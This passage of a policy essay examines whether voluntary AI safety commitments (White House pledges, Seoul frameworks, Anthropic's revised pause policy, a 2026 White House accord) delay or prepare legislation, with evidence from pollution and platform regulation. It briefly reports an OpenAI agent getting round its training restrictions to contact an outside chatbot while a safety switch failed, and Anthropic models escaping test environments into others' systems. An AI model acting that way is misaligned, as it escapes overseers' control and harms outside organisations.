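A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, because describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

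High scores also need careful interpretation. Half the companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. All 16 got credit for describing what their models can do, which companies also do to sell those models.

The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. If a company already paid people to find flaws in its software and extended this to AI because customers asked, it would score a point even though the pledge had changed nothing. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the study, had raised this problem in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a year after the first companies signed. In the same article, the policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". The magazine found better testing and watermarking,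 but little meaningful transparency.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. The first group had only two more months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices were already closer to the commitments before it signed. This would be a selection effect like those in the pollution schemes. To measure the pledge's own effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before July 2023 and what similar companies did without signing.

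### What counts as protecting children

The signatories promised to protect children but didn't say how. Meta received the point for this commitment because it worked with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A different indicator might measure whether a company can detect child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta would fail it, by Wang and colleagues' account, because it encrypts messages so that it can't read them. Meta could reply that the pledge was about AI and that encryption also protects children's privacy.

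Bommasani told MIT Technology Review that Meta, Amazon and Anthropic should have explained how their work with Thorn reduced risks. Without that evidence, outsiders know the partnerships exist but can't tell whether fewer children come to harm because of them. OpenAI also received the point for this indicator, which didn't measure whether its chatbot was safe for children, an issue in the state attorneys general's lawsuit.

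The promise of "robust" watermarks leaves a similar gap. Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether a company had a watermarking system. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested whether watermarks survive ordinary edits, such as compressing an image or changing a clip's speed. They made five images, five videos and five audio clips, watermarked them with Meta's tools and edited each in two ways. The detectors still recognised all ten edited images and nine of ten edited videos, but only one of ten edited audio clips. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that if "robust" meant surviving such edits, Meta would meet the standard for images but not for audio, even though it had a full score for watermarking.

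### The frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise at an AI summit in Seoul. They included the large American developers, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, each company promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and not develop or deploy models that exceeded those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

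Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

According to GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks of this kind by March 2026. At least 16 companies had promised to, so by GovAI's count at least four had not done so a year after the deadline. Some companies have been slow to keep other promises too. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet done so.

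A company can publish a safety framework and still be unsafe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which had both signed at Seoul, and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

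The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades partly reflect its view of what safety requires. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models. It also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Critics of self-regulation would agree with the warning, but it doesn't show whether Mistral did what it promised at Seoul.

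### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have also changed their promises as competition has grown. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic has kept some restrictions even though they cost it money, and is fighting the US government in court over them.

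Anthropic gave up its best-known voluntary commitment, which was to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Its original policy of September 2023, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. By May 2025 the policy was more specific, and Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, it would "pause training until" that security was in place and good enough.

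The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the later version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

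On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. In the new version, the company listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place in time | Restrict the model and, if necessary, pause training | No general promise to pause |
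| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, and must explain why in a risk report |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | The general promise applies | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
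| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | The general promise applies | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its filters against questions about weapons. The old policy would have required it to protect its most capable models from theft by foreign governments, but the new one makes this a recommendation to the industry. Neither of the new promises to delay applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when people might most want a company to stop. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions for delaying are met, and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

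This resembles the strategy that did well in Han and colleagues' model, which was to act safely only towards rivals who had agreed to do the same. However, Anthropic mostly can't see what its rivals are doing.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place, such as protecting a model from the world's most capable hackers. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

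Two researchers writing for GovAI add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop work for months. They disliked the revision at first, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they decided that it was better for the company to drop the promise openly than to keep one it would probably not honour.

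That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour but a weaker one of the system of voluntary promises, because a promise to pause matters only when a company would lose a lot by pausing. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its word.

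On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the central charge, that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, also accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

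Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Exame adds that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Its signatories are right that Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but this doesn't show whether its models are more dangerous than other companies'. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that the signatories include both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words without agreeing on what it should do instead.

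Anthropic's explanation suggests it needs rules that bind its rivals too. In March 2026, the GovAI researchers said Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. In June, Anthropic said it would bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to discuss self-improving AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

### OpenAI's pauses

Competition hasn't always prevented restraint. OpenAI paused work on some of its models twice in 2026, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

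In August, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its models' trial-and-error training. It also improved the security of its tests, but Kahn (2026) reported in September that the improvements were insufficient, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an AI agent to search for obscure information without internet access. The agent looked for a way around the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. OpenAI had based its safety argument on the model being unable to reach the live internet. It stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing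 of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. The pause ended on 1 October.

When new generations of models arrive weeks apart, 11 days is a significant delay. The pauses therefore suggest that AI companies will sometimes slow down even when others don't. But both pauses followed visible failures, whereas OpenAI released Astra after the model crossed the highest threshold for hacking.

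OpenAI's promises may have made the September pause more likely, because the company had written down an assumption and could see it was false. But it had other reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits over the hack and the FTC's early inquiries. The pauses don't show that OpenAI would stop because of a worrying test result alone, before anything had gone wrong.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one employee's judgement, but Coxon had worked at both companies.

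### Breaking, revising and reinterpreting a promise

A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what it promised without having changed the text. xAI did this when it missed its own deadline for a final framework, and outsiders could prove it because the promise included a date.

A company that openly revises a promise, as Anthropic did, avoids that kind of proof because it is no longer acting against its stated policy, though critics can still compare the two texts and complain. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, then raises the limit to 70 when a model scores 48. It could do this every year and never break its promise. A perfect record of compliance therefore means little unless outsiders also check when and how often the company has changed the promise.

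Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy clearer, and others narrowed it. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic stopped requiring that standard to protect against employees with extensive access to its models. It argued that too few people could steal a model this way to affect the risk much. This may be true, but Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it and then judged whether it had met it.

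Narrow interpretation is the hardest to detect because neither the commitment's wording nor the company's claim to have kept it changes. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for those documents because they thought the commitment required more than public disclosure. The original White House text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have truthfully said that most of the commitments didn't apply to it. The version signed by companies in September 2023 closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

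An outside body that checks compliance can catch breaches, but it can't stop a company from revising its commitments. It can catch a company interpreting them narrowly only if it has the authority to decide what they mean. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish new versions before they took effect. The 2026 policy also allows publication on the day they take effect, so outsiders may get no time to object.

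Even where the law regulates AI developers, they can sometimes change or break their voluntary commitments without penalty. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

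Companies could make their promises firmer by agreeing to tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after 90 days' public notice, and only for models they had not yet begun to train. This would keep much of the flexibility that defenders of self-regulation value, while preventing a company from loosening a limit just as a model approached it. It would also lead to disputes over what counts as loosening. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between some of its safety assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough testing. The change may have made its models safer or less safe, and under a rule like this, someone outside the company would have to decide which.

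## Whether voluntary commitments delay legislation or prepare it

A company's voluntary commitment can affect legislation even if the company later weakens the commitment, because legislators and voters may rely on it when deciding whether a law is necessary. If they conclude that companies are dealing with the problem, binding rules may be weaker, come later or never be passed. But legislators can also learn from a commitment what is feasible, and may then make it compulsory.

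### When a campaign costs more than it gains

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled pre-emption in three steps. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If they do, both sides lobby the legislators, who set the rule.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, citizens campaign and end up with 6. If companies voluntarily deliver benefits worth 6.5, a law would add only 3.5, which is less than the cost of the campaign. Nobody campaigns, and citizens end up with 6.5 instead of 6. The companies gain too if their voluntary measures cost them less than the law and the fight over it.

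If a law would give citizens benefits worth 10, and campaigning for it would take effort worth 4, they would end up with 6. Companies therefore have to deliver at least 6 voluntarily to prevent a campaign. If they made only a token gesture worth 2, the law would still add 8, and citizens would campaign for it. But voluntary action protects citizens only if they know what the companies are really doing.

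| What companies deliver | What citizens believe they deliver | Do citizens campaign? | What citizens end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 6 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | No | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | No | 2 |

In the last row, companies have pre-empted the law and left citizens 4 worse off than a campaign would have. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, most people never learned which companies missed their 2020 climate targets, because the press hardly covered the failures.

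The size of the companies' offer depends on both how much harm the law would prevent and how strong the campaigners are. If campaigning cost 9 instead of 4, companies would need to deliver only 1. An environmental group with one person working part-time on AI is in roughly the same position as these weaker campaigners.

The model also leaves out what happens after citizens decide whether to campaign. A real company can deliver 6.5 this year and 2 the next, once the campaigners have moved on to something else, and they would then have to organise again. To escape a law, the company would have to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

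Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found in American data that companies cut toxic releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The model predicts this, since more members make a campaign easier to organise. The evidence is not conclusive, because such states may also have stricter inspectors or managers who care more about pollution.

Waiting can do harm even if a law eventually passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Egorov and Harstad, uses a model that includes consumer boycotts and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A regulator has some reason to wait if companies might act first and spare it the expense of making and enforcing a rule.

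### What people want after companies act

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments on Americans to test whether voluntary action reduces the demand for strict laws. They recruited 1,708 members of the public, two samples of government officials totalling 1,531, and two groups of environmental activists: 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition.

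Each participant first gave an opinion on a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies had voluntarily done something less drastic. In the packaging case, either all manufacturers or only half of them used recycled plastic, at least 70 per cent in some versions and only 30 per cent in others. After answering, each participant considered a second scenario in which the share of companies taking part changed but their action did not. The other issues were tuna fishing, cars' fuel economy, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, and wind turbines that kill birds.

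The table shows how many points activists' support for the law fell on a scale from 0 to 100, as reported in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). The ranges cover the three issues that each activist considered.

| Voluntary action | Audubon supporters | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies take a large step | 20 to 21 | 17 to 19 |
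| All companies take a small step | 13 to 16 | 10 to 13 |
| Half take a large step | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Half take a small step | 1 to 3 | About 0 |

Whether the whole industry took part mattered much more than how big a step it took. In an article for Forbes, Malhotra (2019) suggests that this may be because voluntary action can replace a law only when everyone joins. If half the tuna fleet stays out of protected waters, the other half can still catch the fish, and people still want a rule that binds those boats.

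Malhotra also describes simulations of the political contest, in which supporters of regulation won in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when all companies took a small step, and 4 per cent when all took a large one. Most of the political benefit to companies therefore came from the small step. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

The difference between half and full participation is probably smaller than the table suggests, because most of the answers came from people who had considered both scenarios and could compare them. When Malhotra and colleagues used only the first scenario each Audubon supporter saw, support fell by 6 to 8 points when half the industry participated and by 17 to 19 when all of it did. Their 2017 working paper reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined, whereas the published article says the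 effect was strongest when all of them did.

The experiments also asked people to assume that companies had kept their word. They therefore test the version of the model in which citizens have reliable information. In that version, people who learn that every food company uses 70 per cent recycled plastic may sensibly judge that a ban is no longer worth its cost. The results for officials are a weak guide to Congress, because fewer than one in ten of those invited took part and about three-quarters or more of the participants worked in local government.

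### When companies make a law more popular

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) examined whether companies' announcements about practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs would persuade people that companies were already dealing with the problem and no law was necessary, or that the problem was serious enough to need one. They found that announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

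The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had done, such as a ban on plastic containers after companies had promised to use more recycled plastic. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice companies had already adopted. A supermarket that sells only cage-free eggs shows that the practice is affordable, which makes it easier to support a law requiring it of everyone. This does not show that shops could cope with a much stricter law, such as a ban on selling eggs.

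The number of companies that act also matters. Suppose a law is still worth 10, but a campaign against a united industry would cost 11, so nobody starts one. Half the companies then act voluntarily, which delivers 3 of the 10, and they stop opposing the law because they already comply. If a campaign now costs only 5, it is worthwhile, since the law would add 7. The companies that acted may join the campaign. Dana and Nadler cite a theory that some firms adopt costly measures to trigger stricter regulation that will raise their rivals' costs.

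Voluntary action is therefore most likely to delay a law when the whole industry takes a small step and the proposed law demands much more. It is most likely to help when some companies take a step that a law could extend to the others. The experiments did not cover AI, so this distinction can only suggest what to look for in AI governance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

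The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control for every company that trains and releases frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that its models don't break into computer systems.
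2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Three of the signatories had recently disclosed hacking incidents, Infosecurity Magazine notes, and these clearly prompted the wording on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

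Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty and creates no new legal requirements. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". They also report that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised them.

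The signatories mention legislation in one sentence: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They add that they will take the steps whether or not the law requires them. They set no date for a law and give nobody the job of writing one, though supporters of voluntary commitments can still read the statement as a first draft. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Amodei said only that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

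Of the scenarios in Malhotra's experiments, the accord is closest to a small step by a whole industry. Zuckerberg described the signatories as the leaders of every major American lab, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Both had signed the White House commitments of 2023, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch that preceded the announcement. If the accord changes little in the companies' conduct but persuades many people that somebody is checking, it would resemble the last row of the pre-emption table. There is no good evidence yet that it has persuaded them, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded by calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation.

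### The bill that failed on the same day

A bill to make reviews of new AI models mandatory failed in the Senate on the day of the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass it, which lets the Senate skip the usual debate and vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

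Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier AI would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. They would also have had to have a safety plan and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Under the accord, companies report to their own boards and can release a model whenever they like.

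The timing doesn't establish that the companies signed the accord to stop the bill, or that Cruz blocked the bill because the accord had made it unnecessary. Cruz objected before the White House released the accord, although he may have known that it was coming. According to Roll Call, he objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that it did nothing about the growing number of different state laws, and that Congress should not act hastily. He did not argue that the companies were already policing themselves.

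Legislation had also stalled before anyone signed. Early that morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were at a standstill and that their committee would not act before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican's bill that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). In mid-September, Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* reported that many Republicans were reluctant to regulate an industry that was driving investment and share prices.

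The politics were also unusual because the companies' leaders publicly asked for more government oversight. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) described Trump as leading the opposition to these calls. In the pre-emption model, companies offer voluntary action to avoid a law the government would otherwise pass, but here the president preferred self-regulation from the start. A sceptic could answer that a company risks little by calling for regulation while the president is certain to refuse it.

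The best evidence for pre-emption is what House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the White House lunch. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review, but didn't commit to any legislation or describe what a law might contain. This suggests that the accord gave him a better explanation for why Congress wasn't acting. It doesn't show that Congress would have acted without the accord, since Johnson had already said on 13 September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

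Another Republican, Senator Thom Tillis, saw the accord as a way of "getting the process started". He hoped that companies would work out which rules they could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification, and that legislatures would learn from this. Warner hasn't treated the accord as a reason to drop the bill. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep pressing for it.

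A better test would compare what legislators did before and after the accord. If several members who had supported mandatory reviews withdrew their support and cited the accord as the reason, that would be evidence that it pre-empted legislation. If a later bill copied the accord's four layers and added penalties, that would be evidence that it prepared the way for legislation.

### How company practice became state law

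Some American states have already turned voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been publishing such documents for over a year, so legislators could point to a working example and companies would have struggled to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The law added fines, whistleblower protections, and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state.

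New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act a few months earlier, but the governor had not signed it. In *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, State Senator Andrew Gounardes's office cited California's law as a reason to sign. The RAISE Act requires the largest companies to have safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

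Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Companies had previously decided for themselves whether to let outsiders check their work.

These laws are good evidence that voluntary commitments do not always prevent legislation, but weaker evidence that the commitments brought it forward. If no company had published a framework, the states might have acted later because they had no model to copy, or sooner because the industry looked less responsible.

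The laws may also be weaker than they would otherwise have been. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which leaves each company to write its own framework. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. Pre-emption can take the form of a law that requires mostly what companies already do.

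Newsom's veto of SB 1047 has explanations besides voluntary commitments, however. His stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and they could have done so without making any commitments.

For the critics, the state laws settle only part of the political question. Legislators decided in public that companies must disclose their frameworks, but the companies still choose most of the capability thresholds and how much risk to accept. A statute that copies a voluntary practice can also preserve the companies' choices.

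State laws have changed what companies want from the federal government. In June 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to build on state measures, including the Illinois bill, which Anthropic also supported (Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). A company that must already meet the rules in three states has less to lose from a similar national rule, and it benefits from one set of requirements instead of several. This resembles the example in which companies that already comply with a law stop opposing it.

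The legislators who wrote the three state laws also still seek voluntary commitments. In September 2026 they asked leading AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent verification, until safety research catches up, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. They evidently thought that their own laws did too little to control the pace of development, and that companies could agree on a slowdown sooner than Congress could.

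### From a code on disinformation to the Digital Services Act

Europe has brought a voluntary code into its legal system in stages. In April 2018 the European Commission asked internet platforms to write a code of practice on disinformation, and warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed that autumn. Their promises included closing fake accounts and making political advertising more transparent.

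When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found that companies applied it unevenly and supplied too little data for anyone to judge the results. In December that year it proposed the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022. The act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

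Meanwhile, the signatories and a wider group of organisations wrote a stronger code with 44 commitments. The Commission brought this code into the framework of the act in February 2025, with effect from 1 July. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check every year whether the large platforms that signed have kept their commitments. Following the code can also help a platform show that it is meeting its legal duty to reduce risks. A platform that stays out still has that duty, so leaving the code no longer lets it escape regulation. Twitter, now X, left in 2023 and remains subject to the act.

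The code probably helped prepare the law, because the companies' poor reporting gave officials specific failures to correct. European carmakers' slow progress towards their voluntary target had played a similar part in the regulation of car emissions.

Bringing the code under the act, however, gave companies a reason to promise less, because they could expect auditors to enforce their promises. Companies could still choose which commitments to sign, and several dropped some before the change took effect. In January 2025, for example, Google told the Commission that it would not carry out the code's commitments on fact-checking. The EU's response was to back the code with a general duty to reduce risks, which applies whatever companies promise but is harder to enforce than a specific commitment to work with fact-checkers.

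### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI. In the House, the most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Its main provisions would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

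As introduced, the bill would also have given the government powers that no voluntary scheme offers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), an official in the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

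Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and that Congress could move quickly on them. Companies have promised or adopted these same practices voluntarily. This fits the idea that voluntary commitments make it easier to pass laws requiring the same conduct, but leave more demanding measures as controversial as before.

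The hardest dispute has been over federal override, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Part of Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced those laws with weaker rules, a federal statute would weaken the binding limits on AI companies, even though it would look like progress from voluntary commitments to law.

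That prospect had receded by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. One is a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

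None of these proposals has become law, and neither has Warner's bill or the one that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

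## When self-evaluation undermines independent oversight

Voluntary action can affect existing regulators as well as laws that legislators are still debating. A company's self-assessment can give a regulator information that only the company has, but a regulator that relies on such assessments may stop gathering its own information.

### Five ways to weaken a regulator

Suppose a company makes gas boilers and tests them for carbon monoxide leaks. Its tests could weaken a safety inspectorate in five ways:

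1. The company sets the scope. It tests new boilers in a laboratory, though most leaks come from old boilers in badly ventilated kitchens.
2. It chooses and pays the assessor. The outside laboratory that confirms the results would like next year's contract.
3. It controls access. The laboratory sees only the boilers that the company sends, and none of the complaints from customers. Outside evaluators of AI models can depend on developers in the same way.
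4. It controls publication. The company announces the passes and files away the failures.
5. The inspectorate cuts its own capacity. Officials see a certificate for every boiler, so they close their test laboratory. After a few years, nobody on the staff can tell whether a certificate is wrong.

Self-evaluation can undermine oversight even when everyone reports honestly. The government's loss of technical expertise is probably the hardest problem to reverse, because a government can rewrite a disclosure rule in months but may need years to train engineers. This loss can also take choices out of politics, since officials who can't judge a certificate can't tell voters when the limit behind it is too lax.

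### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996 requires highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

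Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although the rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that filed none.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Plants, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The pollution control board's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and manufacturers sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because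 the board didn't follow them up.

### The experiment

The board then worked with the researchers to test a different system. The sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

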